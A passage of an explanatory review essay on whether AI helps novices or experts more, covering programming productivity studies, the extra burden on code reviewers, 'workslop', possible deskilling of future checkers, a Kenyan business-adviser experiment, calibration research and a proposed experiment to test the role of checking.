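| Peng and colleagues | Autocomplete | Years of coding | Time to pass twelve tests | Less experienced gained more |
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete | Tenure | Completed tasks | Less experienced gained more |
| Daniotti et al. | Any AI, up to 2024 | Career stage | Commits | Clear gain only for senior developers |
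| Becker and colleagues | Chat and an early agent | Familiarity with the code | Time per job | Experts slowed down, most on familiar work |
| Sarkar | Agent | Years of work | Share of code accepted | More experienced accepted more |
| Anthropic | Agent | Knowledge of the task | Verified success | Novices succeeded about half as often |

A programmer with 20 years' experience who changed jobs last month would count as experienced in the Copilot trial but as a short-tenure employee in the company experiments. She would also know her new employer's code far less well than METR's developers knew theirs. The results from the company experiments and METR's first trial may therefore be compatible. In both, AI seems to have helped more when people knew less about the code they were working on. They may have had more room to improve, which could explain this pattern without any difference in how well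 people checked AI output.

AI can appear to help or hinder the same developers, depending on the outcome measured. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47 per cent more lines of code for each hour they had expected a job to take, but they took longer to finish. In the company experiments, Daniotti and colleagues put the rise in commits at about 13.6 per cent, roughly half the rise in completed tasks. Their own finding that only senior developers gained is also based on commits, and they leave code quality to future research.

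The tasks differed just as much. Becker and colleagues point out that the simple web server in the Copilot trial is unlike most programming work and probably resembles a lot of the code the AI was trained on. The AI was therefore likely to be right, and the tests would catch many of its mistakes. On a large, mature project, code can work and still break the project's rules. In early tests on some of the projects in METR's first trial, agents working alone often got the core functionality right but left out documentation or important tests. A newcomer who ran such code might think it was finished, while someone who knew the project would see what was missing.

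The date of METR's first trial matters because models have improved so much since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure this progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025, during the trial, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, it had reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. The trial's tasks took two hours on average, so a current agent could probably do many of them alone, and the 19 per cent slowdown is best read as a result about early 2025.

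Models have improved less at work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Better models may therefore help beginners most on programming tasks with good tests, where the AI is usually right and the tests catch many of its mistakes. Experts may keep their advantage in deciding what to build and whether the result is good enough.

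None of these studies randomly assigned agents this capable to both beginners and experts. Such a trial would need programmers willing to do some of their work without AI, and METR was already struggling to find them in 2025.

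## Who checks the extra work, and who will be able to in future?

Most studies of programmers measured what AI did for the person using it. But on many software projects, someone else has to review the code before it becomes part of the product, so AI can help one developer while giving a colleague more work.

In the worked model, the novice who never checks saves an hour per task. Suppose a colleague spends 20 minutes checking each draft and redoes the ones they reject. With the AI that is right 30 per cent of the time, redoing drafts adds an average of 40 minutes per task. Together they save no time, although the novice would still record a saving of an hour.

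### Open-source projects after Copilot

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) looks for this transfer of work in open-source projects owned by Microsoft. Anyone can propose a change to such a project by opening a pull request, which experienced members review and often send back for corrections. The preview version of Copilot, released in June 2021, officially supported five programming languages. Xu and colleagues compared 1,660 projects written mainly in those languages with 1,095 written in others, over the year before the release and the year after.

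Projects in the supported languages gained 4.3 per cent more pull requests than the others. For the same number of pull requests, contributors also made 2.4 per cent more changes to their code after submitting it. Xu and colleagues sorted 1,699 contributors by how many commits they had made before the release. The least active quarter later made 43.5 per cent more commits. The most active quarter, the core contributors, made 19 per cent fewer commits and reviewed about 6.5 per cent more pull requests. Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped less experienced people write more code, and that experts lost time reviewing it.

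The extra reviews seem too few to explain the lost commits. Before the release, a core contributor made an average of 976 commits and 166 reviews a year. Xu and colleagues estimate the change at about ten more reviews and 164 fewer commits, so each extra review would have had to displace about 16 commits. That could happen if every review took much longer than before, but the study didn't measure how long reviews took.

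Some of the drop may come from sorting people by past activity, as with the Alibaba ratings, because the busiest contributors in one year are often less busy the next. The published equation has no separate trend for busy contributors that would remove this effect. This objection applies less to the rise in reviews, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 9 per cent of the time.

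Xu and colleagues also could not see who used Copilot. Access to the preview went mainly to employees of Microsoft and GitHub and to maintainers of popular projects, so many of the least active contributors may not have had it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024), another study of Copilot, found that core developers increased their contributions more than peripheral ones did, and that developers needed more time to coordinate merging code. The evidence that AI makes it more work to combine people's code is therefore stronger than the evidence that beginners gain at experts' expense.

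In some cases the burden on reviewers is obvious. Xu and colleagues mention cURL, an open-source project. In January 2026 it stopped paying people for reports of security flaws, after a flood of AI-generated reports took up its reviewers' time without turning up anything useful. Sending such a report takes almost no effort, but someone who understands the software has to read it before dismissing it.

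### From code to finished software

In the GitHub study *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), three generations of AI tools together raised commits by 180 per cent. The number of projects developers worked on rose by only about 50 per cent, and releases, the packaged versions of a program that users can install, rose by 30 per cent. The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because developers from the same year might have been using AI privately. The table shows what each type of tool added, five to seven months after adoption.

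| Stage | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated |

A backlog of code waiting for review could explain only part of these figures. Demirer and colleagues counted pull requests when developers opened them, before any colleague had reviewed the code. With autocomplete, nearly all of the fall in the gain came before that point. With sync agents, the gain fell from 109 to 65 per cent before pull requests were opened and from 65 to 20 per cent afterwards, so review by colleagues can explain at most about half of the drop from commits to releases. Some of the earlier loss may come from developers checking their own AI's code.

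Review is only part of what happens after a pull request. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* lists product decisions, quality assurance, legal compliance and release procedures among the steps that delay software. Demirer and colleagues did not time any of them. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because a team that publishes monthly could put twice as many improvements into each version without publishing more often. The release figures cover only developers who had issued a release shortly before adopting the tool, about a quarter of the autocomplete group.

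Async agents may shift more of the work to reviewers because they open pull requests themselves. With all three types of tool combined, pull requests rose by about 150 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. However, the researchers could not isolate the effect of async agents on releases, so the 30 per cent excludes it and the true gap between the two increases may be smaller.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort that AI has not speeded up. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, it multiplies the output of the next by

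G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ is how strongly a stage's output depends on the stage before, and σ is how easily extra output from the earlier stage can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which give ρ = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula gives G = (0.75 × 3.28⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3), or about 1.54. This is a predicted rise of 54 per cent in the number of files changed, and the actual rise was 51 per cent. Applying the formula four more times predicts 9 per cent more releases, and the actual increase was 10 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59 per cent.

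The researchers chose two numbers to match five results, so the fit is less impressive than it looks. Human effort in the formula also includes everything people do at each stage, from testing to deciding what to build, so we can't tell from the model how much of the bottleneck is review.

The gains shrank again once software reached the public. New iPhone apps rose from at most about 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before. The additional apps may have been worse, or people may not have had time for more, a problem that faster code review would not solve.

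Some problems appear only later, when people have to maintain the code. In a study by He and colleagues, summarised in the newsletter *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, projects that adopted Cursor produced code faster at first, but the advantage faded within months. The code remained about 35 per cent more complex than it would otherwise have been, and automatic checks produced about 18 per cent more warnings. This is compatible with Sarkar's finding that organisations using Cursor's agent did not undo significantly more of their changes, because code can be hard to work with and still stay in the product.

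### Workslop

In offices, the equivalent problem is called "workslop", meaning AI content that looks professional but lacks the substance to move a job forward. Scott's *The Workslop Crisis*, published by the software company Workday, cites research by Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp. The research found that about 40 per cent of US workers had experienced workslop, and that each case took a colleague around two hours to rework. The researchers estimated the loss at about $9 million for a company of 10,000 people.

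These survey figures are much less certain than a record of working time, because respondents had to guess whether a colleague had used AI and remember how long the repairs took. The developers METR studied misjudged how AI affected their own working time, so these recollections could easily be wrong by a large margin. Colleagues also passed on poor work before AI existed, and the figures don't show how much of the total loss is new.

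Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, report from another survey that 66 per cent of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. The figure doesn't show how often they did so, and skipping the check is sensible when the AI is reliable and little is at stake. Lockey and Gillespie also describe a case where a lot was at stake, in which Deloitte Australia apologised for AI-generated errors in an A$440,000 report for the federal government.

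*AI Debt* (2026) argues that measuring the productivity of the person using AI misses costs that fall on the judges, teachers, managers and clients who receive the output. Users also have less reason to check when other people bear these costs. In Lijo's example, checking is worthwhile because a missed error takes so long to clean up. If a colleague cleans it up instead, the user gains little from checking. Similarly, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions research which found that service workers neglected to check AI content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

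Checking is also tiring and unrewarding. Karen Feigh, a Georgia Tech engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, reviews the research in an essay for The Conversation, republished by the Kansas Press Association as *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026). Writers usually know when a draft is good enough, but checkers don't know whether any errors remain. Airport screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones, and people checking a tool that is usually right may likewise become less alert. When a checker finds a mistake, someone has to correct it and check again, and people are less likely to make a correction the more work it takes.

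Feigh does not claim that checking always cancels out the benefit of AI, and the few direct measurements suggest that the time it takes varies. METR's developers spent 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, while Alibaba's agents judged a suggestion in seconds. Neither measurement includes the time of a colleague who received the finished work.

### The training of future checkers

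If checking work takes expertise, somebody has to keep training experts. Junior lawyers, analysts and programmers have traditionally learned by doing simple tasks for senior colleagues, who corrected their mistakes. AI is good at many of these tasks. The worry is that firms will give them to AI, so fewer people will get the practice, and in ten or twenty years too few will be able to judge what the AI produces. Each firm may still find it worthwhile to give these tasks to AI, because doing so saves money now, while a junior it trains may leave for a competitor.

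*‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (Tate and Yang, 2026) describes how the decline could reinforce itself. Expert reviewers who are overwhelmed by AI output may resign, and the more junior people who replace them may trust the AI more and approve its work faster. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

The argument combines a claim about jobs with a claim about learning. Lichtinger found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI, which supports the claim about jobs. But even if firms kept hiring juniors, those juniors might learn less because AI does the part of their work they would have learned from.

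*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with software developers, most of whom said that learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading and by trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to write a piece of code or which library to use, but still asked about business rules and the overall design of the software. This saves seniors some time, which may partly make up for the extra code they review, and the remaining conversations are about information an AI is less likely to have. But these are developers' beliefs about their own learning, and tests might give a different answer.

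Some junior work teaches little. A trainee lawyer probably loses little by no longer formatting citations, but may lose the practice they most need by no longer looking for weak clauses in contracts. The next generation of checkers may need different skills. The accountant in Anthropic's example could catch a script's mistakes without knowing how to program, so losing practice at writing code would matter less to her than losing practice at accounting.

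### Does working with AI teach or replace practice?

To find out whether people learn from AI, researchers have to test them without it. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a way to do this for people who check whether claims are true. Some time after practising with AI, they judge claims they have not seen before, with no AI to help. The measure of learning is

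transfer effect = average later score after practice with AI − average later score after the alternative

Whether working with AI makes trainees better or worse at finding errors depends on what practice they would otherwise get. Suppose they find 60 of 100 planted errors with no practice, 70 after a month of working with AI, and 80 after a month of working without it. The month with AI would help someone who would otherwise have had no training to find ten more errors, but a junior whose firm used to give them the work to do by hand would find ten fewer than if they had kept doing it that way.

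Few experiments include both comparisons and a delay, but several have found that AI can hinder learning. Trattner reports that in an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, programmers who were randomly given AI while working with an unfamiliar library understood it less well afterwards. How they used the AI seemed to matter, but they chose this themselves, so more motivated programmers may have used it differently.

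*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but after losing it they did worse and were more likely to give up than people who had never had it. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI leads people to expect immediate answers. Giving up early would particularly hurt checking, because checkers often have to keep looking without knowing whether there is anything to find. However, participants used AI only briefly and took the unaided test straight afterwards, so the results may reflect a temporary change in effort and do not show a lasting loss of skill.

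A longer study of competitive schooling found a similar pattern. Trattner reports that Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students began using AI, their homework marks rose but their closed-book exam marks fell, and they later did worse in the entrance exams that decide where they can study next. The students were not assigned AI at random, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers accounted for other differences between early and late adopters.

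The closest evidence on checking itself comes from a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, in which people judged whether claims were true while talking with an AI. They were more accurate with its help, but their accuracy before receiving help did not detectably improve between sessions. Their accuracy on new claims immediately after using the AI fell over the four weeks. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so boredom or harder claims could also explain the decline.

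The design of the tool can change the result. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, secondary school students with unrestricted AI did better in maths practice than students with no AI, but worse in a later test taken without it. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided the harm. In another study that Trattner describes, Buçinca and colleagues found that people did better on their own afterwards if the AI had given contrastive explanations, which set one option against another, than if it had explained only its own choice. Karny and colleagues found that AI helped people with a decision-making task while they had it, but did not detectably change their skill afterwards.

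These results suggest that people are more likely to learn from AI when they still have to make an attempt and can see whether it worked. The support agents who kept their speed during outages had sent suggested replies and watched customers react. AI is more likely to replace practice when it gives learners the finished answer to a problem they needed to work through.

### Experts can lose skills too

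Experts also need practice to keep their skills. Trattner cites research on pilots in automated cockpits, whose seldom-used flying skills deteriorated. Mental skills such as navigating and remembering procedures declined the most.

A study of colonoscopies raises the same concern about doctors. Budzyń and colleagues measured how often doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4 per cent before their clinics introduced AI to 22.4 per cent afterwards. If AI caused this fall of about a fifth, it would be serious, because these doctors would be worse at finding what an AI had missed. But the study compares two periods, and the patients or the way the clinics worked could have changed between them.

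Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* summarises a three-month experiment by David Autor and Tanya Rodchenko that assigned AI at random to patent attorneys. AI improved the quality of the attorneys' work at every level of seniority. The researchers also tested what the attorneys had learned by scoring their redlining, which means marking the changes that a legal draft needs. Senior attorneys who had used AI for 90 days showed better judgement than those who had not. Junior attorneys showed no average gain from using AI, but more of them scored high and more scored low.

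This is better evidence about future checkers than a test of school maths, because redlining is a form of checking and the attorneys were doing their normal jobs. It suggests that the gap between senior and junior judgement can widen. Perhaps senior attorneys learned by comparing the AI's drafts with what they already knew, while only some juniors could do the same. The evidence does not support the strongest version of the worry, that AI stops juniors in general from learning, though three months is a short part of a legal career.

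A law firm would have found it hard to tell from the work alone which juniors' own judgement had fallen behind. The juniors' work improved with AI, as everyone else's did, and that presumably included the work of some who had fallen behind. The firm would have had to test juniors without AI to find out which of them could be trusted to check its output.

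## Is it the ability to check that matters, or something else?

The clearest case so far of AI making weaker performers worse off comes from a field experiment in Kenya with 640 small business owners, who ran food stalls, farms, clothes shops, internet cafés and the like. In 2023 the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the owners access to a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp. The other half got links to International Labour Organization training guides, which hardly any of them mentioned later.

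Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, could not detect an average effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been below the median before the experiment did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the AI, and those above the median may have done over 15 per cent better. The loss is the firmer of these two results. Chance alone would produce a loss that large less than 1 per cent of the time, and a gain as large as the stronger owners' about 7 per cent of the time. (Otis and colleagues put the loss at about 8 per cent in a 2024 draft.)

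The figures come from owners' survey answers over about two months. The adviser was assigned at random in both halves of the sample, so a natural recovery from a bad month can't explain the result, though it might explain the Alibaba ratings.

### What the owners did with the advice

Weaker and stronger owners used the adviser in much the same way. About 90 per cent of the weaker owners asked it at least one question, compared with 86 per cent of the stronger ones, and the median user in each half received 15 suggestions. Otis and colleagues trained a statistical model to tell weak businesses from strong ones, and it did no better than guessing, whether it used the owners' questions or the adviser's answers.

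In the surveys, weaker and stronger owners described different recent changes to their businesses. Among weaker owners, 41 per cent of those without AI mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to the AI adviser raised that share by 12 percentage points. Stronger owners showed no such increase. Those with AI used about a fifth more uncommon words in their descriptions than those without it, such as "headphones" and "detergent", which Otis and colleagues take as a sign that they were making changes specific to their business. One began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

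The appendix by Otis and colleagues includes a conversation between the adviser and one of the weaker owners, who sold milk. When the supplier raised its price, the seller did the same and lost customers. The adviser's suggestions included buy-one-get-one-free offers, which would be expensive for someone whose costs had just gone up. The seller then asked what else to sell and chose other dairy products from a list of five ideas. Later, the seller reported that there was no reliable supplier, customers did not like the new products, and yoghurt had failed. The adviser replied with another list of ideas, the first of which was to make cheese.

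One of the stronger owners ran a fast-food place beside a minibus terminus and wanted to stand out from the competition. The adviser's suggestions included unusual dishes, a loyalty scheme and community events. The owner objected that new dishes would cost more to make, that customers on low or middle incomes might not pay for them, and that community events could be expensive. The adviser then proposed cheaper versions, such as dishes made from affordable local ingredients and a paper loyalty card.

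The milk seller discovered the problems by trying the advice, while the fast-food owner thought of some beforehand. But these are two of 281 conversations, and stronger owners as a group did not ask for more detail about suggestions than weaker ones did.

### Judgement or the means to act?

These results are what the hypothesis predicts for unchecked advice of mixed quality. The research team gives a similar explanation in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, that the key factor was whether an owner had the judgement to tell good AI advice from bad. The researchers had told every user that the advice could be wrong and that they should think carefully about what to act on, but this general warning was not enough to protect the weaker owners.

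But nobody measured how well the owners could tell good advice from bad. The claim that weaker owners chose worse advice assumes that discounts and advertising hurt their businesses, and these can't hurt every business. Stronger owners without AI mentioned them 55 per cent of the time, slightly more often than weaker owners with AI. Perhaps a discount helps a busy shop sell more but only costs a quiet one money. The surveys recorded which changes owners made but not how much each change earned or lost.

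Money is another possible explanation. Otis and colleagues sorted owners by revenue and profit, so the stronger half could also afford more. Monthly profits ranged from about 2,650 shillings (roughly $15) near the bottom of the sample to over 55,000 near the top. An owner near the bottom might see that renting out gaming accessories is a good idea but not have the money to buy any, though the same owner could cut a price right away.

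A lack of money explains weaker owners' failure to gain better than it explains their losses. They lost nearly a tenth of their income, so they probably did something harmful. But people can also lose money by carrying out a sensible idea badly, as the milk seller may have done by adding dairy products without a reliable supplier. In an interview with Columbia Business School, David Holtz, one of the researchers, says he thinks stronger owners were better at telling useful advice from useless advice and also knew how to act on what was useful.

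One could separate these abilities by asking owners to rank suggestions for somebody else's business, where the results are already known. An owner with good judgement but no money would do well on that test. If such owners also lost income when they used the adviser, judgement could not be the whole explanation.

The same knowledge often helps people both spot a problem and fix it. Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026), in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, interviewed 27 people at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. The interviewees said they spent most of their effort making AI drafts good enough to send to a client, which meant verifying facts, tracing sources and replacing whatever did not fit local rules, language or customs. Someone who knows the local rules can both see that a paragraph is wrong and rewrite it. The interviews don't show who gained most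 from AI, but they suggest why researchers find it hard to separate the two abilities.

### Measuring the ability directly

If the ability to check matters most, a measure of it should predict people's gains better than their grades or experience do. The study by Anand and Idan comes closest to testing this. In it, skill at working with AI predicted who gained, but grades and prior knowledge did not. The 179 participants were Texas A&M University students, mostly engineering undergraduates, who studied how language models work for at least three hours a day over three days. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except language models. In the exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group averaged 56 per cent and the others 48 per cent.

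Students who started with little knowledge gained the most from ChatGPT if they were skilled at working with AI, and much less if they were not. Both groups had plenty of room to improve, so that alone was not enough to produce the largest gains.

It is unclear what the measure of skill captured. Anand and Idan say in one place that students rated their own skill, but elsewhere that the measure came from observed behaviour instead. If it was a self-rating, it may partly reflect confidence. Dropouts could also have affected the result, since 20 students left the group without AI and only nine left the groups with it.

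The measure also mixes prompting with checking. The experiment's rules barred students in the ChatGPT group from comparing its answers with a textbook or a lecture, so they could check an answer only by relying on what they already knew or by asking ChatGPT again. Prompting may therefore have mattered more than checking.

Another result suggests the same. Some beginners in the ChatGPT group received a list of the main topics in a recommended order. They averaged 45 per cent in the exam, compared with 38 per cent for beginners without the list, and the list seemed to help the least skilled users of AI most. Both findings are only weakly significant. Students can use such a list to decide what to ask about, but it does little to help them check whether an answer is true.

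Ma and colleagues measured checking on its own. After the 20 professionals had worked with the AI agent on the attrition model, they spent 30 minutes without AI, improving one flawed piece of work and evaluating another. About 70 per cent noticed that an analysis of who used a software tool had left out everyone who didn't use it. But nobody noticed that the text in another part explained what a negative correlation would mean without mentioning that the correlations there were close to zero.

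Most participants caught mistakes they could see by reading the text, but almost none caught those that required comparing a claim with the evidence. If this is typical, people mostly check by noticing what looks wrong, even when the evidence is on the same page. Ma and colleagues warn that they could not confirm that these exercises measure how well someone checks an agent's work during a real task.

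In the main task, participants who left more decisions to the agent finished more of the job but understood it less. Those who pasted the whole brief into the agent completed 82 per cent of the required work on average, compared with 18 per cent for those who explored the data and divided up the problem themselves. The second group's work scored higher for validity, at 65 per cent against 51. Only 17 notebooks had a validity score, so this difference is much less certain than the difference in completeness.

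The participants who took the most care had therefore finished the least work after half an hour. Counting finished notebooks would suggest that the agent helped them least, although it might have helped them most in producing a valid model. Novices produced more complete notebooks than experts, so whether AI seems to favour novices or experts can depend on whether researchers grade quantity or correctness.

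### Knowing your own limits

People can also benefit from AI without being able to tell whether a particular answer is right. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested this using a task with almost no way to check answers. They showed 732 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. Some participants also saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs, and knew that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. Participants had no source to consult, and nobody told them whether they were right.

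Caplin and colleagues separated two traits that most studies combine. Ability is the share of photographs a person gets right without AI. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches that share:

calibration = −|average confidence − share correct|

A perfectly calibrated person scores zero. Someone who judges 60 per cent of the photographs correctly and is 65 per cent sure on average scores −0.05, while someone equally accurate but 80 per cent sure on average scores −0.20. An overconfident person will tend to overrule the AI when accepting its estimate would be better.

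People with low ability gained more from the AI, as expected given their greater headroom. Among people of equal ability, those who were better calibrated gained more. A one-standard-deviation increase in calibration raised the benefit of AI by 20 per cent, and people who knew they were bad at the task gained the most. People with low ability also tended to be worse calibrated, which reduced their gains. Caplin and colleagues estimate that if everyone were perfectly calibrated, AI would narrow the gap between strong and weak performers by nearly twice as much.

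One of them, the economist Daniel Martin, looked for the same pattern among 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. He reports in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) that they agreed with a panel of experts 90.1 per cent of the time without AI and 90.6 per cent with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better tended to gain about 0.5 percentage points more from AI, a difference as large as the average gain. Less accurate radiologists also tended to gain more.

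These are associations, so they don't show that training radiologists to be better calibrated would help. The link with calibration was also too weak to distinguish from chance in the largest of the three experiments Martin combined, and when he used another common measure of calibration.

Calibration overlaps with checking, because both affect when a user rejects an AI's answer. But a well-calibrated user who can't find a single error may still do well, because they know that the AI's judgement is usually better than their own. They also need a fair idea of how accurate the AI is, which Caplin and colleagues gave their participants.

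### An experiment that closed most of the gap

*Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, by Guillermo Cruces and colleagues, describes the experiment in which AI closed three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated people. That result seems to point away from the hypothesis. The researchers recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had finished secondary school and no more than half of a later course, and the more educated group had finished more than half.

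Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business. They had to read several sources and write a reply that explained the cause and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model. Participants could earn up to about $18 for good work, when the hourly minimum wage was a little over $1.

AI raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more educated participants by 0.83. Everyone then answered questions about the problem without AI. People who had used AI did no worse than those who had not, and less educated users did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. But a substantial gap between the two education groups reappeared.

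The hypothesis concerns AI output with errors that matter, and this task probably produced few such errors, since participants had all the information they needed in front of them. Cruces and colleagues also found that people who relied heavily on the assistant did well even if they put little time and effort into the task. This would be surprising if the assistant's answers had needed much correction.

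The result is therefore compatible with the hypothesis, but we would expect the same result if only headroom mattered. It does count against the broader claim that AI mainly benefits more educated people. An experiment with the same participants and a less reliable assistant would be a much better test of whether checking matters.

### What the rival explanations predict

If headroom determines who benefits, the people with the weakest unaided performance should gain the most, whatever the quality of the AI's advice. This fits the results from the education experiment and the support agents, and it explains part of the results from the photographs. But headroom cannot explain why access to AI made weaker owners in Kenya worse off, because having room to improve doesn't cause a loss.

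If prompting skill matters most, the differences should appear in the AI's answers before anyone judges them, and should disappear when everyone receives the same answers. Some evidence from Argentina supports this. More educated participants there wrote more detailed prompts and organised their work with the assistant somewhat better, which may be why a small gap remained. Better prompting may also be why experienced programmers accept more of an agent's code.

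Prompting explains much less in Kenya, where the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. About a third of the owners had used ChatGPT at least weekly before the experiment, and the adviser's effect on them was not detectably different from its effect on the rest. The advice could still have differed in quality, because two answers that cover the same topics in similar words may not suit a particular shop equally well.

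If calibration is what matters, telling people how accurate they and the AI are should increase their gains, even if they get no better at finding errors. The checking hypothesis does not predict this. The photograph results are a good reason to take the calibration explanation seriously, but participants made only yes-or-no judgements and knew how good the AI was. A business owner choosing among 15 suggestions has no comparable score to go by. Even if they know their own judgement is poor and decide to take advice, they may not know which suggestions to follow.

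If effort matters, more time or a better reason to look should help people who already know enough to find the errors. The consultants who accepted GPT-4's wrong recommendation with time to spare are strong evidence for this. But effort can't replace knowledge. One designer with little data experience told Ma and colleagues that she "cannot really pick out issues, but I will keep reading", and her notebook scored only 38 per cent for validity. Another novice spent the whole session asking the agent questions and built almost nothing. The business owners in Kenya had their own income at stake, so lack of motivation seems unlikely to explain their losses.

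The ability to carry out advice should matter when people have to act on it, and much less when the AI's output is the finished product. Two shopkeepers who choose the same good suggestion may get different results, and a loan or a reliable supplier would narrow the gap between them without improving anyone's judgement. This is the strongest alternative explanation for the results in Kenya, because Otis and colleagues sorted the owners by income and could observe only the combined result of choosing advice and acting on it. It explains little about the photographs, where people acted on a judgement by moving a slider.

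Selection into use means that people who would have done well anyway choose AI, or choose it for the right tasks. If selection explains a difference between groups, the difference should shrink when researchers assign AI at random and set the task. Selection is a serious worry with the GitHub records and the Claude Code sessions. It can't explain the difference in Kenya, where access was random and nearly equal shares of weaker and stronger owners used the adviser. The owners chose which problems to raise, but both groups raised similar ones.

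No single explanation accounts for all of these results. Checking, or something close to it, is the most plausible explanation when the advice varies in quality and people must choose among suggestions. Even then, nobody has separated its effect from that of the ability to act on a good choice. The evidence for calibration is more direct, because Caplin and colleagues measured it separately from ability, but that evidence comes from narrower tasks.

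### A study that no longer counts

One paper appeared to provide the missing evidence from a real company. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* online. According to The Decoder, it claimed that at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers, teams with an AI tool found 44 per cent more new materials and filed 39 per cent more patents. The paper credited the gains to the judgement of top researchers, who were supposedly better at spotting the AI's promising suggestions.

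MIT disowned the paper on 16 May 2025 after a confidential review. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the paper's footnote, had raised concerns about it and say that nobody should rely on its findings. Privacy rules prevent MIT from disclosing the outcome of the review, so outsiders can't tell whether any part of the data is sound.

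The paper is therefore not evidence for or against the hypothesis. Acemoglu and Autor say researchers had already discussed the paper extensively, so articles written before May 2025 may present it as evidence that judgement decides who gains from AI.

### An experiment that would settle it

All of these studies compare people who differ in more than their ability to check. A better experiment would give equally skilled people the same AI output and vary only their means of checking it.

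Suppose the task is to prepare a company's accounts from invoices. The researchers first test everyone without AI, then randomly divide people of similar skill into four groups. Two groups work alone, and two start from the same AI-written drafts, which contain a known number of errors. One group in each pair also gets a tool that flags totals that don't match the invoices but doesn't give the right figure. Everyone gets the same amount of time and the same pay for accurate work. The table shows invented scores out of 100.

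| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the checking tool | 50 | 58 | 8 |
| With the checking tool | 55 | 75 | 20 |

The groups without AI are needed because the tool could also help people find their own mistakes. In the example, this raises their scores from 50 to 55. The hypothesis is supported if AI improves scores more with the tool than without it, and in the example it improves them by 12 points more. If only headroom mattered, the gain from AI would be slightly smaller with the tool, since someone who already scores 55 has less room to improve than someone who scores 50.

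The design also addresses the other explanations. Prompting can't matter because nobody writes a prompt, and selection can't matter because the researchers assign people to conditions. They could limit the role of calibration by telling each person their own earlier score and how often the drafts are wrong. The ability to implement advice would matter little, because the score depends on the finished accounts and not on a business's profits. Effort is harder to hold fixed, since a tool that flags problems also reminds people to look for them. A dummy tool that takes as long to use but checks something irrelevant, such as the formatting of dates, would help to separate the effect of effort from that of the ability to check.

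The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with drafts that are almost always right. The hypothesis predicts that the tool would then add very little. If the tool still added as much as before, it would probably be doing something other than exposing the AI's errors.

To learn whether the ability to check explains who gains from AI, researchers would also need to test both novices and experienced accountants. Experienced accountants should catch more errors without the checking tool, so the tool should help novices more and shift the gains from AI towards them. If the tool helped both groups equally, a difference in their ability to check would be unlikely to explain why they gain unequally from AI.

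The hardest part would be choosing the errors. They would have to resemble the mistakes current models make in real accounts, because people who catch obvious planted errors may still miss subtle real ones. Participants who expect errors will also check more carefully than they would at work, so the experiment would be better run as part of an ordinary job, with somebody correcting the accounts before anyone uses them.

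## What happens when people use AI for work they cannot judge?

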